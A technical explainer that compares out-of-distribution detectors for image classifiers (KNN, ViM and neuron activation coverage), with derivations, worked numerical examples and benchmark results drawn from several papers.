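$$p(\mathrm{ID} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\, p_{\mathrm{out}}(z)}$$

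and the classifier accepts the input if this probability is at least some value $\beta$. To proceed, they need an assumption about $p_{\mathrm{out}}$. They take it to be a constant $c_0$ wherever the ID density is low, and zero where the ID density is high. In the low-density region, the condition $p(\mathrm{ID} \mid z) \ge \beta$ rearranges to

$$p_{\mathrm{in}}(z) \ge \frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\, c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

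Inserting the density estimate and solving for the distance gives

$$r_k(z) \le \left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\varepsilon\, c_b\, n\, c_0}\right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

In the theorem, $-\lambda$ equals the right-hand side, and the cutoff in the previous inequality separates low density from high density. Under these conditions, thresholding the $k$-th distance gives exactly the same decisions as the Bayes rule with estimated densities.

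The equivalence does not establish how accurate the estimated densities are. For that, the proof relies on an earlier result in which the expected error depends on two terms, $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$ and $\sqrt{1/k}$. Both go to zero if $k$ grows while $k/n$ shrinks. For CIFAR-10, with $k = 50$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $m = 512$, the second term is 0.14, but the first is $0.001^{1/511} \approx 0.987$. Halving the first term with $k$ fixed would take $2^{511}$ times as many stored features, so the result does not guarantee accurate densities at realistic sizes. KNN probably works anyway because trained features vary mainly in a few directions, which makes the effective dimension much lower than 512.

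### Real OOD data are not spread evenly

The assumption of a constant OOD density does not hold for the paper's test sets. If OOD features were spread evenly over the low-density region, every OOD dataset would give about the same error rate. But with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, KNN accepted as in-distribution 18.50% of images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 47.84% of those from Places365. With an ImageNet network, it accepted 10.90% of Textures images and 78.15% of Places365 images.

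Evenly spread features would also be very easy to detect, because on a sphere with hundreds of dimensions, almost all points are nearly at right angles to any given stored feature. The features of real OOD images often lie much closer to particular classes. For example, a leopard's features may lie close to those of cats.

When the OOD density varies, the best score is the ratio $p_{\mathrm{in}}/p_{\mathrm{out}}$, and the ID density alone can rank inputs wrongly. Suppose half of all inputs are OOD. At feature A, the ID density is 0.1 and the OOD density is 0.5, so the probability that A is ID is $0.1/0.6$, or 17%. At feature B, the densities are 0.05 and 0.01, so the probability is 83%. Even if KNN estimated the ID densities perfectly, it would rank A as more likely to be ID than B.

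Sun and colleagues chose the even spread to assume as little as possible about unknown data, and they describe the theory as a complement to the experiments. The even spread is a reasonable default because a detector with only ID data cannot estimate $p_{\mathrm{out}}$. Relative Mahalanobis distance uses the overall distribution of training features in place of $p_{\mathrm{out}}$.

### Accuracy in the original experiments

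The main CIFAR-10 comparison used a ResNet-18 and five far-OOD datasets. Sun and colleagues trained one network with cross-entropy and another with supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), a loss that draws images of the same class together. SSD+ is an earlier detector that applies Mahalanobis distance to the features of a SupCon network. The AUROC percentages were:

| Detector and training | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
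|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, cross-entropy | 91.25 | 93.80 | 92.12 | 88.50 | 88.64 | 90.86 |
| Energy, cross-entropy | 91.22 | 98.05 | 95.59 | 89.37 | 91.02 | 93.05 |
| Mahalanobis, cross-entropy | 97.80 | 73.61 | 98.63 | 92.91 | 69.56 | 86.50 |
| KNN, cross-entropy | 95.48 | 96.84 | 95.52 | 94.96 | 89.93 | 94.55 |
| SSD+, SupCon | 99.68 | 98.48 | 95.16 | 97.70 | 94.72 | 97.15 |
| KNN, SupCon | 99.52 | 99.48 | 96.74 | 98.56 | 95.36 | 97.93 |

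With the cross-entropy network, KNN has the best average, but energy has a slightly higher AUROC on three of the five datasets. KNN's average is higher than energy's because of SVHN and Textures. Mahalanobis distance beats KNN on SVHN and iSUN but does much worse on LSUN and Places365. KNN is better than Mahalanobis distance mostly because it is more consistent. Its worst result is 89.93%, compared with 69.56% for Mahalanobis distance.

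The ImageNet experiments, which used a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy, had a similar pattern. KNN accepted 54.68% of OOD images on average and energy accepted 58.41%, but KNN did better on only one of the four test sets, Textures, where it accepted 10.90% and energy accepted 53.72%. Energy also had the higher average AUROC, 86.17% against 84.37%. A different mix of OOD datasets could easily reverse the order of the two detectors.

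Detectors that keep the training features instead of fitting a Gaussian vary widely in performance. On the CIFAR-10 SupCon features, KNN had an average AUROC of 97.93%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, reached 93.47%. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data, reached 65.16%.

### What the normality test adds

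Sun and colleagues attribute KNN's advantage over Mahalanobis distance to the fact that KNN assumes nothing about the shape of the data. They used the Henze–Zirkler test to check Mahalanobis distance's assumption that the features of each class are Gaussian. The test compares the characteristic function of the data, which uniquely identifies a distribution, with that of a multivariate Gaussian. It rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class at the 0.05 significance level.

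The rejection is hardly surprising, because penultimate features in a ResNet are averages of ReLU outputs and so are never negative, whereas a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative values. With thousands of images per class, a test can also detect departures from a Gaussian that are too small to matter.

Normalisation may also explain part of KNN's advantage. KNN normalises its features, while the standard Mahalanobis detector does not. Across the 44 ImageNet models of Müller and Hein, KNN accepted 48.9% of OOD images on average, compared with 42.5% for plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the normalised version. On eight CIFAR-100 networks, the averages were 50.9% for KNN, 52.5% for plain Mahalanobis and 44.1% for the normalised version. When both detectors use normalised features, Mahalanobis usually does better, even though it models the features as Gaussian and they are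 not.

### What contrastive training changes

KNN needs a feature space in which images of the same class are close together and unfamiliar images are far from every class. Cross-entropy doesn't directly enforce this, because it is computed only from the logits.

SupCon acts on the distances themselves. During training, a small extra network called a projection head turns each penultimate feature into a shorter vector, which the loss normalises to a unit vector $u_i$. If $P(i)$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same class as image $i$, the loss for that image is

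$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{u_i^\top u_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \ne i} e^{u_i^\top u_a/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss falls when $u_i$ points in the same direction as vectors of its own class and away from the others. The detector still uses the penultimate feature. Features from the projection head gave worse results on every OOD dataset, probably because its 128 outputs keep less information.

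On CIFAR-10, SupCon raised the average AUROC of KNN from 94.55% to 97.93% and lowered its FPR95 from 29.15% to 11.07%. On the same network, SSD+ had an FPR95 of 16.52%. KNN also did better than SSD+ on four harder OOD sets, including CIFAR-100, where KNN accepted 38.83% of the images and SSD+ accepted 45.50%. On ImageNet, SupCon raised the AUROC of KNN from 84.37% to 90.91%, although the result on Textures got slightly worse.

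The loss may not explain all of the improvement. The CIFAR-10 network with SupCon trained for 500 epochs in batches of 1,024 images, while the cross-entropy network trained for 100 epochs. The longer-trained network was also more accurate, at 95.07% against 94.21%. Giving both networks the same amount of training would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of longer training.

It is also unclear whether KNN outperforms Gaussian detectors on contrastive features. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 38.47% for KNN and 63.24% for SSD+. Müller and Hein used a SupCon ResNet-50 and other OOD datasets, and found 47.0% for KNN and 44.5% for normalised Mahalanobis distance.

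Contrastive training can also make KNN worse. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) studied classifiers trained on narrow kinds of images. KNN's two reported AUROC figures were 65.0% and 73.8% on a ResNet trained with cross-entropy, but 51.0% and 60.4% on one trained with SupCon. A plausible reason is that a loss that pulls the features of each class together also removes details that don't help separate the training classes. When all the training images come from one domain, those details can include the properties that would identify an image from elsewhere.

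### How far KNN depends on the backbone

KNN can be applied to any network that produces features, and Sun and colleagues call it "model-agnostic", but its accuracy varies widely between networks. In their tests on a ViT-B/16, a common transformer, KNN beat Mahalanobis distance on all four ImageNet test sets. Müller and Hein tested six ViT-B/16 networks with different training recipes. KNN beat plain Mahalanobis distance on three and lost on three, and its FPR95 ranged from 35.6% to 65.5%.

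KNN's performance also depends on the type of network. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, used nearest neighbours to find unfamiliar objects in driving scenes, where every location in the image needs its own score. They compared each local feature with 100,000 stored ones and averaged the distances to the nearest three. On the synthetic benchmark StreetHazards, they measured average precision, which is higher when a detector ranks true anomalies above false alarms. With ResNet-50 features, nearest neighbours scored 15.30% and an energy-type score reached 23.87%. With a small vision transformer, nearest neighbours scored 45.69% and the energy-type score 18.16%.

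Galesso and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how transformers split their features into separately computed parts, called heads. Adding a similar structure to convolutional networks improved their results too. They also observed that OOD detection often peaked before the network had finished learning its main task, then declined, so the checkpoint with the best classification results may not be the best one for KNN.

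In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, and retuned KNN's $k$ for each network. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 7% for the detector alone and 10% for the network alone. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

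KNN was among the more stable detectors in that study, with an average AUROC of 87.93%. Some modern training recipes, such as MixUp and CutMix, use blends of two images. These raise classification accuracy but compress the features, so those of ID and OOD images overlap more. This hurt detectors that use the network's outputs or specific activation patterns more than those based on distances. Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend detectors like KNN for heavily regularised networks.

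They also checked whether the detectors mistake difficult ID images for OOD ones. MSP separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but this dropped to 67.70% for misclassified ID images. KNN's AUROC fell only from 89.13% to 83.96%. An unusual photograph of a dog can be misclassified and still have a feature close to those of other animals.

A developer may be able to judge in advance whether a network suits a distance-based detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) examines neural collapse, the tendency of each class's training features to shrink towards their mean late in training while the means spread out evenly. If the collapse were complete, every stored feature would equal its class mean, so for any $k$ up to the class size, KNN would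 only measure the distance to the nearest mean. Storing a large bank of features would then have no advantage over storing one mean per class.

Real networks collapse to different degrees. In tests that included CIFAR-10, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that eight measures of collapse correlated with detector rankings, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70. Detectors based on class prototypes or decision boundaries did better in more collapsed networks. The researchers then trained a simple model on these measures from one architecture, VGG-13, and used it to choose a shortlist of detectors for ResNet-18 networks. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55–80% of the gap between always using the best single detector and using the ideal detector for each network. A developer can compute the measures from training data alone, before seeing any OOD images.

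## ViM, which combines features and logits

Mahalanobis distance and KNN compare features without using the last layer's weights, while the energy score uses only the logits. Wang and colleagues ran detectors of both kinds on one ImageNet network and found that each kind missed images the other caught. On Textures, a score called Residual, which uses only the features, had an AUROC of 97.66%. The best score based on logits or probabilities, at 86.92%, was KL Matching, which compares an image's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities of each class. On iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, KL Matching did better, with 92.95% against 76.76% for Residual.

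Residual and KL Matching also disagreed on individual images. Each ranked some OOD images among the most suspicious 5% that the other did not place in the most suspicious half. ViM therefore adds one extra class to the classifier's output, meaning "none of these". The class has no training images or learned weights, and its logit is computed from the part of the feature that looks unusual.

### Two ways to measure what the logits miss

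The last layer ignores any part of a feature that lies in its null space. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, built a score called NuSA on this fact. If $h^{\perp}$ is the part of the feature $h$ in the null space, then

$$\mathrm{NuSA}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 - \|h^{\perp}\|^2}}{\|h\|}$$

This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the directions that affect the logits. It equals 1 when the whole feature affects the logits, and a lower value means the input is more likely to be out-of-distribution. Cook and colleagues included the ratio in the training loss of small networks, so their version was not post-hoc. Wang and colleagues computed it on a network that was already trained, where it had an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures.

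Residual takes its directions from the training data instead of the weights. The $D$ directions along which training features extend furthest form the principal subspace, and Residual measures the length of the part of a feature vector that lies outside this subspace.

Suppose features have three numbers, the logits depend on the first two, and training images vary widely in the first and third but hardly at all in the second. The feature (3, 0, 4) has a NuSA score of $3/5 = 0.6$, which suggests it is out-of-distribution, even though large third values are common in training. Its residual is 0. The feature (3, 4, 0) has a perfect NuSA score of 1 but a residual of 4, because training images almost never have a second value that large.

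Residual also works on networks that have no null space. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its last layer can respond to every direction. When it does, NuSA is 1 for all images. Wang and colleagues found that Residual beat NuSA on both Textures and iNaturalist. Residual still doesn't account for which class an image resembles, and they suggest this is why it does poorly on iNaturalist, where the plant species differ only in fine details.

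### How the residual becomes an extra logit

Three steps prepare ViM, using training features but no class labels:

1. Move the origin of the feature space to $o = -(W^\top)^+ b$, where $^+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that exists for any matrix. The logits are then $W^\top(h - o)$, with no separate bias term, and a feature exactly at $o$ has a logit of zero for every class.
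2. Stack the shifted training features as the rows of a matrix $X$ and compute the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. The remaining $N - D$, where $N$ is the number of features, become the columns of a matrix $R$.
3. Compute the scaling constant $\alpha$ from $K$ training images:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_c f_c(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \|R^\top (h(x_i) - o)\|}$$

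Three more steps score a new input $x$:

4. Compute the residual norm, $r(x) = \|R^\top (h(x) - o)\|$.
5. Multiply it by $\alpha$ to get the virtual logit, $f_0(x) = \alpha\, r(x)$.
6. Append the virtual logit to the $C$ ordinary logits and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the ViM score:

$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c(x)} + e^{\alpha r(x)}}$$

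A higher ViM score means that the input is more likely to be OOD, the reverse of the convention for the other detectors.

If the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, step 1 removes the bias exactly. Linear independence requires at least as many features as classes. With 768 features and 1,000 classes, the pseudo-inverse gives only the closest approximation. Step 2 resembles principal component analysis but measures variation around $o$ rather than around the average feature.

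The residual must be scaled because softmax is sensitive to the size of its inputs. If unscaled residuals were typically around 2 and the largest logits around 20, the extra class would almost never receive noticeable probability. The constant $\alpha$ makes the average virtual logit on the training images equal to their average maximum logit.

### ViM as the residual minus the energy score

The formula simplifies if the score $p = \mathrm{ViM}(x)$ is converted to log-odds. Dividing the two sides of the softmax gives

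$$\frac{1}{p} - 1 = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{f_c(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)}}$$

and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) = \alpha\, r(x) - \ln \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c(x)}$$

The transformation is strictly increasing, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. The last term is the energy score with a temperature of 1, so ViM ranks inputs by their scaled residual minus their energy score.

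Take a classifier with three classes whose training images have a mean maximum logit of 8 and a mean residual of 2, so $\alpha = 4$. Two images both have logits of 6, 1 and 0. The softmax confidence is 0.99 and the energy score is 6.01 for each, so no detector that uses only the logits can tell them apart. The first image has a residual of 1, which gives a virtual logit of 4 and an OOD probability of

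$$\frac{e^4}{e^6 + e^1 + e^0 + e^4} = \frac{54.6}{461.7} \approx 0.12$$

The second has a residual of 2.5 and a virtual logit of 10, and its OOD probability is about 0.98. The log-odds are $4 - 6.01 = -2.01$ for the first and $10 - 6.01 = 3.99$ for the second.

A high logit can outweigh a large residual. If the second image had logits of 12, 1 and 0, its OOD probability would fall back to about 0.12.

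The score is not a calibrated probability. An ordinary training image with logits of 8, 1 and 0 and a residual of 2 gets an OOD probability of almost exactly 0.5, because $\alpha$ makes the virtual logit equal to the largest real one on average. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject many ID images, so the threshold has to be set from the scores of ID data, as with the other detectors.

### The OpenImage-O test set

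Many out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet take whole categories from other datasets, and these can overlap with ImageNet classes even when the names differ. For example, the "bubbly" category of Textures contains pictures that fit ImageNet's "bubble" class. A test set with one narrow theme can also favour a detector that suits that theme. To avoid both problems, Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O from the test set of OpenImages v3, which holds 125,436 Flickr images collected without a list of class names.

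Human labellers examined each image separately, alongside the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked as most likely and the most similar image from each class. They decided whether the image belonged to any of the ten classes, and could also mark it as difficult. At least two people judged each image, and the 17,632 images that they agreed were OOD became the test set.

An ImageNet object outside those ten suggestions could go unnoticed, but OpenImage-O is still one of the cleaner test sets. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of several test sets and found ImageNet objects in 4.9% of those from OpenImage-O, 2.5% from iNaturalist, 20.2% from ImageNet-O and 20.0% from Textures, even after the removal of four overlapping categories.

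### Accuracy on ImageNet

The main experiments used two networks. BiT is a large residual network trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ViT-B/16 transformer was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, and then on the 1,000 classes. ReAct, one of the baselines, limits unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. The AUROC percentages were:

| Detector | OpenImage-O, BiT | Textures, BiT | iNaturalist, BiT | ImageNet-O, BiT | Average, BiT | Average, ViT |
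|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.16 | 79.80 | 87.92 | 57.12 | 77.25 | 89.40 |
| Energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 | 94.90 |
| KL Matching | 88.96 | 86.92 | 92.95 | 65.68 | 83.63 | 90.89 |
| ReAct | 88.94 | 90.64 | 91.45 | 67.07 | 84.53 | 95.11 |
| Residual | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 | 92.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.10 | 97.33 | 85.70 | 80.37 | 86.62 | 96.02 |
| ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 | 96.23 |

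On BiT, ViM's average is 4.29 points above the next-best method's. ViM also beats Residual and energy, the two scores it combines, on all four test sets. Its largest margin over the better of the two is 6.8 points, on OpenImage-O. The two scores evidently carry different information on this network.

ImageNet-O exaggerates ViM's lead. It contains images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class, which puts detectors based on confidence at a disadvantage. Without ImageNet-O, ViM would still lead on BiT, averaging 93.25% against 90.34% for ReAct, the next best.

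On the transformer, ViM leads Mahalanobis distance by only 0.21 points, and Mahalanobis distance does better on iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. With one checkpoint and four test sets, that difference is too small to rank the two detectors. ViM beats both of the scores it combines on all four test sets.

Wang and colleagues tested four more networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and ViM had the highest average AUROC on each. The margin ranged from 0.22 points on the transformer DeiT to 1.74 on the convolutional network RepVGG. But on DeiT, with the threshold set to keep 95% of ID images, ViM did worse than plain softmax confidence, accepting an average of 69.95% of OOD images compared with 66.43%.

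In Müller and Hein's broader comparison across ImageNet models, ViM performed best on average among the earlier detectors. Mahalanobis++ had an average FPR95 7 points lower than ViM's, but ViM was as good or slightly better on some models.

### How to choose D and alpha

The dimension $D$ sets how much variation counts as ordinary. If $D$ is too small, the residual includes common differences between familiar images. If $D$ equals the number of features, the residual is zero.

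Wang and colleagues suggest setting $D$ to the number of classes, or to between one third and two thirds of the feature dimension when there are too few features for that. They used 1,000 for BiT and 512 for ViT, and performance on both changed little over a wide range of values. Their default of 512 for smaller networks cannot be used for ResNet-18, which has only 512 features.

Wang and colleagues also multiplied $\alpha$ by various factors, where a larger factor gives the residual more weight relative to the logits. Results on some test sets improved when the factor changed, but leaving $\alpha$ alone gave the best results overall. Equal weighting is a sensible default when nothing is known about the OOD inputs. A developer who expects one particular kind may do better with a different factor, and they note that tuning for it is easy.

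### Why small residuals are a problem

With BiT, ViM came third on iNaturalist, behind KL Matching and ReAct. Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual carries too little information there. The average residual norm was 4.65 for iNaturalist, 5.04 for OpenImage-O, 5.16 for ImageNet-O and 8.16 for Textures. The AUROC of the Residual score rose in the same order, from 76.76% to 97.66%, which fits their explanation. Adding the residual to energy still raised the AUROC on iNaturalist from 84.47% to 89.30%.

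The small residuals depend on the network as much as on the photographs. With the ViT features, Residual alone had an AUROC of 98.57% on iNaturalist, and ViM reached 99.41%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a newer transformer, EVA02-L. ViM was the best on the iNaturalist plants, accepting only 1.2% of the OOD images.

Near-OOD inputs are probably difficult for ViM. An unfamiliar animal, for example, has fur, eyes and legs like the animals in the training data, so the network will probably represent it along the directions it already uses for them. Little of its feature vector then lies outside the principal subspace, so the score depends mainly on the logits.

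A small residual can even cancel a useful signal from the logits. In the three-class example, suppose an OOD image has logits of 6, 1 and 0 and a residual of 1.5. Its log-odds are $6 - 6.01 = -0.01$, almost the same as those of a typical training image with logits of 8, 1 and 0 and a residual of 2. The energy scores alone, 6.01 and 8.00, would have separated the two images.

Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD results show this pattern. OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard, which contains classes related to ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose 5,879 images Bitterwolf and colleagues checked individually for ImageNet objects. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for detectors, so the far-OOD group includes iNaturalist and OpenImage-O.

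| Detector | ImageNet with ResNet-50, near / far | ImageNet-200 with ResNet-18, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 / 85.23 | 83.34 / 90.13 |
| Energy | 75.89 / 89.47 | 82.50 / 90.86 |
| ViM | 72.08 / 92.68 | 78.68 / 91.26 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On both benchmarks, ViM has a higher AUROC than MSP and energy for far-OOD images but a lower one for near-OOD images. Since ViM contains the energy score, the residual must be making near-OOD detection worse on these networks.

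Stronger backbones can change this. With EVA02-L, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that ViM was the best of the 21 detectors on SSB-hard, with an AUROC of 92.7%. They also assembled 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that careful relabelling had shown to contain no ImageNet class. These images look so much like the known classes that the original annotators mislabelled them. On this set, ViM with EVA02-L had an AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 68.9% for energy and 84.2% for relative Mahalanobis++. With a ResNet-50, ViM reached 71.4% and energy 71.5%, so adding the residual did not help.

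### Blank images

The formula also has a weakness near the shifted origin $o$, where a feature's logits and residual are both near zero. With 1,000 classes, such a feature gets an OOD probability of only about $1/1001$, far below that of a typical training image, so ViM would accept it as in-distribution. MSP would reject it, because the highest class probability would also be about 0.001.

Bitterwolf and colleagues observed failures that fit this description. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected all of them. On a pre-trained ViT, ViM rejected the black images but accepted all the white ones and 46% of the grey ones. On at least 21 of the 26 models they tested, ViM failed more than one of their 17 synthetic tests. They did not trace the cause for ViM, so features near the origin are only a possible explanation.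 A blocked or broken camera produces plain images like these, so a separate check for them would be a simple precaution.

### Refinements of the residual

Later experiments support measuring the residual separately. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* first scales every feature to length 1 and still finds larger residuals for OOD images, on both a ResNet-50 and a ViT, so the difference cannot be due only to longer features.

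*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) points out that ordinary distances can hide such a signal. If two features differ by 10 in the principal subspace and by 1 outside it, the total distance is $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, so the residual adds only half a per cent and would barely affect a nearest-neighbour search. The imbalance is worse in networks whose features have collapsed into a few directions.

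ViM's residual norm gives equal weight to all directions outside the principal subspace. In *MaRS* (2026), a study of pathology images, fewer than a third of those directions held over 90% of the residual variance. OOD images stood out more in the remaining directions, where in-distribution images hardly varied. A Mahalanobis distance inside the residual space, which gives these low-variance directions more weight, detected OOD images better than the plain norm. This result may not extend to near-OOD photographs, since Ren and colleagues found that low-variance directions mostly added noise when separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

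*NECO* (2023) instead measures the part of the feature inside the principal subspace. It relies on OOD features tending to become nearly orthogonal to ID features late in training, which leaves them with a small projection onto that subspace. Its description of ViM gives only the residual norm, which is the Residual score, and omits the logits.

### When features and logits fail together

Combining two scores helps only if they make different mistakes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with a hybrid that adds normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores. The hybrid beat both individual scores for some models on Textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or on ImageNet-OOD, a harder set of unfamiliar objects. ViM did not consistently beat Mahalanobis distance and MSP either.

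In one of their examples, a ResNet-18 was trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%. The logits are computed from the same features, so adding them cannot restore the missing distinction.

To estimate how common such overlap is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, which a real detector could not do. Even with features from a very large pre-trained transformer, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed more than 5 points below perfect. They call this gap irreducible for any method that uses the features, which is too strong, because a non-linear detector could in principle separate features that a linear one cannot. But where the penultimate features of familiar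 and unfamiliar images coincide, ViM cannot tell the images apart, because it computes both the residual and the logits from those features. A detector would need information from earlier layers or from outside the network.

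## NAC, which checks whether each neuron is in a familiar state

KNN, ViM and most Mahalanobis detectors read only the last stages of a network. Neuron activation coverage (NAC) can also use earlier layers, and it examines neurons one at a time. It first records how each neuron behaves on a sample of training images. A new image then scores as in-distribution if most of its neurons behave in ways that were common in that sample. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, introduced the method. (Yibing Liu, the first author, is not the Liu of the energy-score paper.)

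### An idea from software testing

Software engineers measure how much of a program their tests run, because untested code may contain undetected bugs. In 2017, Pei and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks. *NCCR* (2025) describes their "neuron coverage" as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold. If a set of test inputs activates few neurons, the others may contain undetected errors.

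Liu and colleagues use the training images as the tests. A neuron state that training images rarely produced is suspect, and an image that puts many neurons into such states is probably OOD. Pei's version of coverage gives one number for the whole network and treats each neuron as either on or off, so with a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.6 and 6 count the same. NAC instead records which values are common and which are rare for each neuron.

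The comparison with software is loose because a neuron in a rare state does not necessarily cause a wrong answer. For OOD detection, it is enough that unfamiliar images produce rare states more often than familiar ones do.

### The state of a neuron

In a convolutional network, NAC treats each feature map as one neuron, so the last block of ResNet-18 has 512. A neuron's state depends on its output and on how that output affects the prediction. Measuring the effect requires a single number that summarises the prediction. NAC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the softmax probabilities $p$ with a uniform vector $u$ that gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$:

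$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{C} u_i \log\frac{u_i}{p_i} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log p_i - \log C$$

$D$ is zero when the network has no preference between classes, and it grows as the prediction becomes more confident. Since $\log p_i$ equals the logit $f_i$ minus $\log\sum_j e^{f_j}$,

$$D = \log\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} f_i - \log C$$

The first term is the energy score. Its derivative with respect to $f_i$ is $e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, which is $p_i$. The derivative of the second term is $-1/C$, and the third is constant, so

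$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial f_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{C} = p_i - u_i$$

If a CIFAR-10 network gives "cat" a probability of 91% and every other class 1%, this gradient is 0.81 for cat and −0.09 for each of the others.

The chain rule carries the gradient back to a neuron with output $z_n$. NAC multiplies it by the output and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

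$$\hat z_n = \sigma\!\left(z_n\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_n}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{C} z_n\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_n}\,(p_i-u_i)\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha t}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the steepness of the sigmoid. Inside the sum, $z_n$ is the strength of the neuron's response, $\partial f_i/\partial z_n$ is its influence on the logit of class $i$, and $p_i - u_i$ measures how strongly the network favours that class. The product is positive when the neuron supports the prediction and negative when it works against it.

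Suppose a classifier knows only cats and trucks. One neuron raises the truck logit by 0.2 for each unit of output and lowers the cat logit by the same amount. On a photograph of a truck, the neuron has an output of 0.1 and the network is 95% sure of "truck". The product is

$$0.1 \times \left[0.2 \times 0.45 + (-0.2) \times (-0.45)\right] = 0.018$$

With $\alpha = 100$, the state is 0.86. If an unfamiliar image produces the same output of 0.1, but the network assigns "cat" a probability of 95%, the product becomes −0.018 and the state 0.14. A detector that used only the neuron's output could not distinguish the two images. But in training, this neuron rarely responds when the network confidently predicts "cat", so a state of 0.14 is unusual.

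A neuron with an output of zero has a state of 0.5. If the network gives every class the same probability for an image, $p - u$ is zero and every neuron has a state of 0.5. NAC could in principle accept that image as familiar, because a neuron that matters for only one class may have a state close to 0.5 on most training images.

The states can also reveal feature changes that leave the logits the same. If the penultimate feature shifts by a vector $\delta$ in the null space of the last layer, the gradients stay the same, but the product for neuron $n$ changes by $\delta_n$ times its gradient. These changes add up to zero across the layer, so a detector that summed the products could not detect them. NAC can, because it checks each neuron separately.

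Liu and colleagues took the KL gradient from GradNorm, an earlier detector that scores inputs by the size of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm's average AUROC was only 54.90% for near-OOD data and 57.55% for far-OOD data. The gradient evidently becomes much more useful when NAC combines it with the neuron's output and compares the result with training data.

### From states to a score

pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nac*, a reimplementation in an open-source library, shows the procedure step by step. Three steps prepare the detector:

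1. Run a sample of training images through the frozen network and compute the gradient of $D$ at the chosen layers, which takes a backward pass as well as the usual forward pass.
2. For each neuron, multiply output by gradient at every position of the feature map, average the products over the map, and apply the sigmoid.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins and count, for each neuron, how many training images fall into each bin.

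To score a new image, the detector computes its neuron states in the same way and looks up the count in each neuron's current bin.

In the general definition, the coverage of a state is its probability density $\kappa$ in the training data, capped at a level $r$ and divided by $r$:

$$\Phi(\hat z) = \frac{\min(\kappa(\hat z),\, r)}{r}$$

With a histogram built from $|X|$ training images, a bin of width $w$ that holds $O$ of them has an estimated density of $O/(|X|\,w)$. Setting $r = O^*/(|X|\,w)$ makes the image total and the bin width cancel:

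$$\Phi(\hat z) = \min\!\left(\frac{O(\hat z)}{O^*},\, 1\right)$$

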